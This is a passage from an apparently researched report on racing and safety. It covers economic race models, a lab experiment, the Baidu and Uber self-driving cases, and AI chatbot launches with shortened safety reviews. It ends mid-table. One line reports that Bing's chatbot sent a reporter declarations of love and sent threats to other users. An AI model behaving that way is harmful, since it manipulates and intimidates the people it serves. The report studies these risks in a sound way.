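The full model has four possible outcomes. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it wouldn't, and especially if the states are nearly level, both race. In between, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. In the fourth outcome, one state is well ahead and pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because the pause is its chance to overtake.

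Roussel and colleagues argue that the first outcome is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This evidence shows what researchers and the public think, but the model depends on what governments think. They also chose the 15% risk themselves, based on surveys of researchers. The median estimate for extinction in those surveys was often around 5%, though many researchers thought some very bad outcome was at least 10% likely. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

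RAND, an American policy research organisation, built its own model of the race to AGI and was less hopeful, concluding that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. The two conclusions are compatible, since Roussel and colleagues also think there is little room for a moratorium at present. But they show that self-interest doesn't rule one out. A government that feared catastrophe enough would want to pause, even if it cared nothing for the rest of the world, if it could be confident that its rival had paused too.

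### Developers who can stop

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two models in which firms watch each other and respond. In both, firms choose how fast to develop the technology, but they have no tests or safeguards that they could drop. The models are therefore about pausing, which is only one of the precautions that competition might discourage.

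In the first model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but a firm that stops can keep selling what it has. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits from then on by 3% if its rival stood still, and carries a 2% risk of disaster. The firm continues. The risk increases as the technology advances, and when it reaches 3%, the firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

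If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Competition still does some harm, since the firms go at least as far as a monopolist would and may go further.

The second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and start again. It adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, which rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. Only development beyond the threshold is dangerous. Firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace". When they are equally advanced, pacing means advancing together no faster than the threshold.

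Suppose that profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed, so pacing gives up two percentage points of growth a year. Racing together is then more profitable than pacing together unless it brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 2% a year. This explains the main result, that firms keep racing when the risk is low. At intermediate risks both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risks only pacing is stable, because even a firm that expects its rival to race does better by holding back.

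Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. Even if safety research moved almost as fast as the firms could, at some risk levels they would race simply because each expected the other to. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

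### Why three laboratories would hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three reasons a laboratory might move too fast, only one of which is rivalry. The laboratory would rather have its rewards sooner. It bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates, since a catastrophe would also ruin its competitors. It also wants to beat them to a commercial prize.

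In Gan's model, three laboratories divide their computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%.

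At the racing speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A laboratory's impatience and its small share of the risk can together explain why it would pass up a reduction of 0.75 points. Gan concludes that the contest for the prize must explain the rest. Removing the contest from the model closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. But if the laboratories are first made to count all the risk they create, removing the contest closes less of the gap. Averaged over the two orders of making these changes, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

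These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest at the level that would make racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The contest is therefore large because Gan used it to account for everything the other two reasons can't. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed behaviour.

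A more useful result from Gan's model is that requiring all three laboratories to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety while they raced would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. Audits that do not limit speed, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in the model. Commercial competition among three companies is enough to produce a very fast race, even without a foreign government.

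### Watching a rival, and being behind one

The models differ on whether developers should know more about each other. In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information can increase or reduce safety. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, so learning the truth would make it safer, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hiding new capabilities for a while makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds.

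Much of this disagreement comes from what developers can do with the information. In the 2013 model they choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only frighten them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models they can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, but only if they can see it. In *Racing to Ruin*, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome if firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped.

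Yet faster news is not always better in that model either. Each firm would prefer to stop second, because it gains ground while it waits for proof that the other has stopped. When news travels slowly, waiting is dangerous, so a firm with moderate trust in its rival may stop at once. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, which can lead that firm to wait instead. When news travels faster still, the firm may again stop at once, because it can count on a prompt response. A firm that strongly suspects its rival would never stop keeps racing however fast news travels.

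Gan finds that if all laboratories published their technical findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Bostrom had argued nearly the opposite in his article on openness, that sharing shrinks the leader's margin and leaves less time for precautions. Gan's ideal case has no leader, but real laboratories, as Gan acknowledges, keep some findings back and publish others late, so Bostrom's account seems closer to how they behave.

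The models also differ on laggards. When each team in the 2013 model knows only its own strength, weak teams take the biggest risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In its model, a laggard holds back until it catches up if the two states are only moderately hostile or if the laggard isn't very capable. A laggard is dangerous if it is both capable and highly hostile. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the laggard may race just because the leader has paused.

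In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races when the firms are pacing. This does no harm because only the leader's capability creates risk, and a follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. Like the 2013 model, this model leaves out accidents with second-best systems.

A laggard should take more risks as it falls behind if it can still win and hates losing, and fewer if it has no real chance. A leader might also get the laggard to hold back through a deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), where the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. If being first is very valuable, the deal works only when the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

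### The experiment

None of these models can show what people do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on *To regulate or not*, tested a simplified race on paid volunteers. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main statistical analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

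Each player ran an imaginary company that was racing one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the points if they tied.

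Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied, but not one who lost, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how often each group chose Unsafe after the first round, and the average earnings of two players who always chose Safe or always chose Unsafe.

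| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Points each, both always Safe | Points each, both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, so that they could not choose a hypothesis after seeing the data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and players who preferred riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

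The scoring may explain the first failure. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 90%. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, that one choice is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. It raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99, or to about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%. The first Unsafe choice was therefore about equally tempting in both groups, despite their different maximum risks.

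The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the others, and the difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model had predicted. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference between the groups in choosing Unsafe is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

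### Copying the opponent, and falling behind

Since neither prediction held, the two researchers looked at how choices changed during the game. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round (*p* = 0.002). The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

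This finding is exploratory, since nobody had predicted it, but it appears in every version of the main analysis that tests for it. It is weaker in the preregistered regression, where the odds rise by about a third (*p* = 0.057). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs, not one player's response to the other.

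The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In an analysis that adjusts for what each player did in the first round, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe (*p* = 0.048). Without this adjustment, the *p*-value is 0.113, which would not normally be considered statistically significant. Both results apply only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

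A simpler version, which estimates a single effect of race position for all players, also finds slightly more Unsafe choices among those who were ahead, but that result isn't significant at the usual level. Players who habitually choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, which could hide a real fear of falling behind. Still, the paper's title presents as the main result a claim that its tables only partly support. A title about copying the opponent would have fitted the data better.

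Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a model of copying to the results, with four types of player. Two always make the same choice, and the other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. Always choosing Safe is never a stable strategy, since an opponent can win with a single Unsafe move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. The model reproduces the broad differences among the three groups, but its best fit needs a lot of random behaviour, so it doesn't explain individual choices very well.

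### From strangers to states

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition. Someone playing alone might also have chosen Unsafe, because it paid more in every round. The experiment can at best show how people respond to what a rival does once they are in a race.

Private risk makes it even harder to draw conclusions about states. In the experiment, a player who lost the race was safe however reckless the winner had been. But if one country loses control of a powerful AI, its rival may suffer just as much, so each side has a reason to want the other to be careful. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that a large enough shared risk would restrain both sides. On the other hand, players bore all the harm from their own setbacks, while some of the harm from a state's risk-taking can fall on others. The experiment can't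 show whether shared risk would have made the players more or less careful.

The players were also anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, so neither could treat the other as a foreign enemy or negotiate a truce. Unlike governments, they saw each other's every move and knew the exact risk. They had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, whereas a government has time to take advice, ministries that disagree, and people who will be blamed if something goes wrong.

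The experiment does make it more believable that a state would cut corners on safety because a rival had. The players had no history of hostility and little money to lose, yet many seem to have matched a stranger's shortcuts. They also tended to return to Safe after the stranger had chosen Safe. If officials respond in the same way, we would expect them to relax a safety rule after seeing a rival relax one, and to react less to a rival that is merely ahead.

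## Self-driving tests in Beijing and Arizona, 2017 and 2018

Self-driving cars are a good test of the argument that racing erodes safety because their developers had traffic laws and test plans to follow. By 2017 Chinese and American companies were visibly competing to develop them. The best-known Chinese developer was Baidu, whose Apollo project shared its driving software with other companies. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, led the American developers, and the ride-hailing company Uber was trying to catch up with it. In July 2017 Baidu's chairman took a hands-off ride on a Beijing ring road, and in March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Baidu and Uber were both in a hurry and had neglected precautions, but there is very little evidence that either was hurrying because of the other country.

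### Robin Li on the Fifth Ring Road

Baidu held its first conference for AI developers on 5 July 2017. Robin Li travelled there in the passenger seat of a car that Baidu had developed with the German firm Bosch, while the audience watched on live video. Gu Weihao, who ran Baidu's intelligent-vehicle branch, sat at the wheel but kept his hands off it throughout, according to CGTN's *Chinese police looks into Baidu’s billionaire CEO’s self-driving ride* (2017). Li told the audience that the ride was very smooth despite quite a few other cars on the road, and they applauded.

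The car was less autonomous than it looked. AFP's *Baidu CEO's self-driving car stunt stumps police* (2017) describes something like a highly advanced cruise control, which could stay in a lane, keep up with traffic and brake for obstacles. In the video, the car appeared to cross a solid line and cut off another driver. *Beijing Police Investigate Baidu Founder's Illegal Driverless Car Ride* (Tang, 2017) cites media reports that it drove over solid lines many times.

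Accounts differ on whether such tests were illegal. Sixth Tone's *Baidu CEO Reprimanded for Riding in Autonomous Vehicle* describes a ban on testing driverless cars on public roads until China had a law for them. AFP calls the tests a legal grey area, and Xinhua's *Beijing police investigate Baidu self-driving car video* (2017) mentions a lack of clear rules. The ordinary traffic law was clearer. *Baidu chief takes spin in a self-driving car* (Fan, 2017) explains that it required a qualified driver to operate the vehicle properly. Baidu kept a driver, Gu, in the car, but he had his hands in his lap and so was not doing everything the law required. Baidu also had safer places to film. It had previously tested cars near its own campus without incident, and a Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that it should have asked for permission or used a closed road.

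Baidu declined to comment at first. A week later, Li said in a talk at Shanxi University that driverless cars would certainly be safer than human drivers once the technology was mature (Liu, 2017, *Robin Li responses for the First Time*). He may well have been right, but the technology in the car on the ring road was not yet mature, so his argument did little to justify the ride.

The police said they supported innovation in autonomous driving but that companies should do it "legally, safely and scientifically", according to Reuters' *Baidu investigated after CEO tests driverless car on Beijing roads*. In November Li told another Baidu conference that he had indeed got a ticket, and joked that if the police were already ticketing driverless cars, mass production couldn't be far away, Yicai Global (2017) reported. The Shanghai lawyer had expected a fine of about 200 yuan ($30), which would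 not deter a company of Baidu's size, and Li had used the ticket for publicity.

### Baidu's timetable and Beijing's test permits

Publicity and product plans are enough to explain the ride, without a race against America. On the same day, Baidu announced an alliance of 50 Apollo partners, including Microsoft and Bosch. It aimed to have self-driving cars on Chinese roads by 2019, according to Reuters. International Business Times' *Baidu CEO faces investigation over viral self-driving car stunt in China* (2017) gives a different timetable, with a fully autonomous car by 2018 and mass production from 2021. Reporters named Google, Tesla and Uber among Baidu's competitors, but that was their own description. Baidu also had little reason to present the day as a contest between nations, since it was showing off a car built with a German partner to an alliance that included an American company.

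In December 2017 Beijing made it legal for companies to test self-driving vehicles. The municipal government's trial guidelines, *北京市关于加快推进自动驾驶车辆道路测试有关工作的指导意见（试行）*, set the goals of reaching the world's technological frontier and making Beijing the first city in China with a system for developing self-driving technology. They allow tests on open roads only if companies protect public safety. Under the accompanying detailed rules, the city had a panel of experts assess each application and authorised an outside organisation to supervise the tests from start to finish.

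These rules permitted something that had been forbidden or legally doubtful, but only under supervision. Li's ride may have made officials work faster, but it can't have prompted them to begin, since AFP reported on the day of the ride that Baidu was already working with the government on rules. The guidelines mention no foreign country, and the only rivals they allude to directly are other Chinese cities.

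In 2018 the Beijing municipal government licensed 56 cars from eight companies for self-driving tests. Baidu benefited most: it had 45 of the cars, and they drove 91% of the roughly 154,000 test kilometres. The city also licensed the Chinese arms of Daimler and Audi, so it did not reserve the permits for domestic firms.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed in a crash with a self-driving car. The car's software was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

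The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did and found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
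|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
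| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay put. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

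The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking very hard, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and give the operator time to take over. The car did not warn her when that second began. By the time it ended, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gently.

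The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### The precautions Uber removed

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. The two companies explained to the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

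After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, the two systems could run together. They had in fact conflicted before, but Uber could have fixed that before it put the cars on public roads.

Removing the second operator was a clearer case of corner-cutting. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's procedures required two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The investigators concluded that a lone operator had more to do and no one to back her up.

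Uber could have watched the operators more closely instead, since each car had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the ban on using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Managers therefore knew about the phone use, and in the middle of that period they removed the second operator, who might have noticed it.

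Earlier accidents are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Investigators counted 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in which Uber's cars were driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind, and two were vandalism. But according to a leak relayed by Fortune (2018), Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck business, emailed senior managers days before Herzberg's death to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day. His count is much higher, perhaps because the investigators included only incidents that happened while the software was driving.

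The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lack of oversight also contributed. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the unit's core values included a "bias for action".

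Uber had no safety division to drop, but it did have the second operator and, arguably, the hard braking, and it took both away.

### Dara's ride, and Waymo

The NTSB did not mention a competitor in any of its 19 findings. This is weak evidence that competition played no part, since accident investigators have little reason to study a company's commercial strategy. Journalists did look into it. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents.

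These employees said staff feared the unit would be closed. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered shutting it down, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The unit's leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride in about April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride", and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Uber also hoped to open a driverless taxi service in Arizona by December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

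In November 2017 a member of the product team sent a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Two days later several engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply by itself. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

In their email, Uber's engineers gave safety as the reason for disabling the brakes, because a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers who weren't paying attention. Uber gave the investigators a similar explanation about false alarms. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, which is true but doesn't show why the engineers acted. Apart from that remark, the only evidence that Uber disabled the brakes to please its boss is that the messages were sent two days apart.

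The evidence about the second operator is better, because Uber itself said it wanted to run more cars. Many developers then believed that a self-driving system improved with every mile it drove, and using one operator per car let Uber log more miles without hiring more people. Morris notes that some employees objected at the time. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". It also told Business Insider that only a few people had received bonuses for hitting milestones, and that it had since abolished those bonuses.

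Competition with Waymo is the obvious explanation for why Uber wanted so many miles so soon, though this is harder to establish. Daisuke Wakabayashi, who reported the story for the New York Times, told Cheddar that Uber was years behind Waymo and "racing to catch up". Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The comparison overstates Waymo's lead, because the roads were different and Google's earlier reports to California had left out thousands of routine interventions, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Still, Uber was clearly behind. Waymo had also accused Uber in court of stealing its technology. They settled in February 2018 (Kopytoff, 2018, *Uber’s CEO on His First 5 Months*), only weeks before the crash.

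Travis Kalanick, Khosrowshahi's predecessor, had called self-driving cars an existential threat to Uber's business, because a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut it. In the 2013 model, a company that believes this has an enmity close to 1, in this case towards a competitor in the same country. The fear proved exaggerated. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and survived, and customers in several American cities can now order a Waymo through its app.

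Uber might have hurried even without Waymo, because it was losing a great deal of money and replacing drivers would have cut its costs. But Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* reports that Eric Meyhofer, the head of the unit, told the Associated Press that Uber would remove its safety drivers in the same time frame as competitors, though only if the cars proved safe. The most reasonable reading is that Waymo's lead made the unit's future uncertain, and its managers hurried to save the unit. On that reading, competition is part of the explanation for the missing operator, but nobody has produced a document that connects the two.

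As far as these accounts show, Waymo did not drop precautions in response to Uber. It was already running cars in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel because its technology was further along. After the crash, Waymo and General Motors kept testing. Uber stopped for nine months, then resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with two people in each car and a speed limit of 25 mph.

### Arizona's competition with California

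Regulators can also race, and in this case American states were competing with each other. Uber's cars had run red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and California regulators quickly stopped its tests. Arizona's governor had allowed tests by executive order in 2015, and companies didn't need to apply. Uber chose the Phoenix area partly for its "favorable regulatory environment", according to a company document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*.

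Arizona had set up a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it met only twice. According to IEEE Spectrum, a representative told the NTSB that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without adding much safety. In giving the committee's reasons, the representative mentioned other states rather than China. Arizona had no earlier test rules to relax, so it had declined to adopt a precaution rather than dropped an existing one.

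Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg died, but by late 2019 the state still had no permit system, and another company could have tested there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more strongly. Its officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. The guidance called for companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator extra training. Although it was voluntary, all six developers in the state applied for permits and used two operators. They kept the precaution that Uber had dropped, even though they were competing with one another.

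### Neither company cited the other country

None of the Uber documents quoted by investigators and journalists mentions China. Uber had little reason to worry about Chinese competitors, since it had sold its business in China to Didi, the leading ride-hailing company there, in 2016 and wasn't competing with Baidu for passengers. Li's published remarks about his ride don't mention America either. An internal document might still turn up in which one of the companies justified a shortcut by citing foreign competition, but both episodes make sense without that motive.

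### Rules on automated driving in 2025 and 2026

Since then, robotaxis from Waymo and Baidu have gone into regular service, and carmakers have begun to sell advanced driver assistance to the public. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system had been steering at 116 km/h and that the driver had taken over only seconds before the impact.

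On 16 April China's industry ministry met representatives of the car industry and told companies not to exaggerate what their systems could do or test unfinished software on customers. In September it published a draft of a compulsory safety standard for driver assistance, meant to apply from 2027. The crash probably made the ministry stricter, but it had already tightened its control of software updates in February. The commercial pressure came mostly from within China. Also in February, BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, had promised driver assistance on nearly all its models at no extra charge, which put pressure on its competitors to match the offer. A single ministry could restrain all these companies at once. The ministry did not stop the technology, and in December 2025 it approved the first two models that could drive themselves in limited conditions, on certain roads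 in Beijing and Chongqing.

American policy moved the other way. Eight days after the Chinese ministry's meeting, the US Department of Transportation announced a new framework for automated vehicles, and Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said America was in a race with China to innovate. The department made it easier for American-built vehicles to get exemptions from safety standards. It also relaxed a 2021 order on reporting crashes. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes if the only consequence was that a car needed towing. A bill in the House of Representatives in early 2026 would have raised the number of exempt vehicles a manufacturer could sell each year from 2,500 to 90,000.

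The change to crash reports is a closer example of cutting corners because of a foreign rival than anything Baidu or Uber did. A regulator reduced reports it had thought necessary, as part of a package it defended by pointing to China. But most of the reporting duty survived, and carmakers had their own reasons to want less paperwork, so the mention of China may have been partly a selling point. Rivalry with China also produced a stricter American rule in January 2025, when the Commerce Department banned Chinese software for internet connections and automated driving from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. However, the ban was a response to worries about spying and sabotage, and it doesn't make American self-driving cars better at recognising a pedestrian with a bicycle.

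## Chatbot launches in the United States and China since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within ten weeks Microsoft and Google had announced rival chatbots. Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public months later because their government made them wait. American developers have shortened their safety reviews several times since ChatGPT's release, and in most of the well-documented cases they were hurrying to beat another American company. The clearest sign of pressure from abroad came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model close to OpenAI's best, and OpenAI's chief executive said he would bring some releases forward.

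### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023. But in mid-November 2022 its executives gave staff about two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model, partly because they feared that a competitor would release one first, according to the New York Times. The Atlantic later reported that the competitor was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but by its own account it was holding back the release to use Claude for safety research first.

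It is harder to say which precaution OpenAI dropped. Paying developers could already use very similar models, and OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023.

Google had kept its chatbots away from the general public. In December 2022, its managers told staff that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, but they also declared a "code red" over ChatGPT that month. An internal presentation, which the New York Times described in January 2023, proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept. Google also set up a "green lane" to speed up approval by the employees who checked that AI products were fair and ethical.

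In March two of those reviewers recommended against releasing Google's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation, the New York Times reported in April. Gennai responded that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether a product went ahead, and that she had corrected their assumptions and added some risks they had missed. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March and called it an experiment. The first three of the four questions have clearer answers here than in most cases. Google shortened an existing review, described the change in its own presentation, and was worried about American rivals.

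In October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, a Microsoft executive told an AI ethics team at the company that senior leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft had just cut the team from about 30 people to seven. It laid off the rest in March 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI.

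In late 2022 Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had done so without the required approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. Skipping a required approval is cutting corners, but there is no published record of why Microsoft did it. The most likely reason is Google's hold on the search market. After the new Bing launched in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

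Some rushed launches quickly hurt the companies responsible. Bing's chatbot sent declarations of love to a reporter and threats to other users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in Google's advertising, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. These episodes support John Havens's 2017 view that carelessness can be bad for business, but they involved errors that anyone could see. It is much harder to spot that a model will help someone write malware.

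### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and planned the launch party before knowing the results. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

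When OpenAI published its safety findings in August, it rated GPT-4o slightly above its "low" threshold for persuasion. That made the model a "medium" risk overall, and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release medium-risk models. A slower process would therefore probably have approved the model too, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in May.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the tests had become shorter still. Eight people familiar with the work said that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days to test its models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The sources blamed competition, and the newspaper listed three American companies, Meta, Google and xAI, as OpenAI's rivals.

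OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. That is a reasonable answer for tests that ask a model thousands of fixed questions, which a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for capabilities that testers find only after weeks of experimenting. METR, an American group that evaluated o3 before its release, cautioned that it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time.

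OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a different tone in September 2026, when he said that AI progress should be slower and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

### Models that came out before their safety documents

With each major model, American developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" that gives the results of their safety tests. In 2024 and 2025, they published several of these cards late.

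| Model | Developer | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
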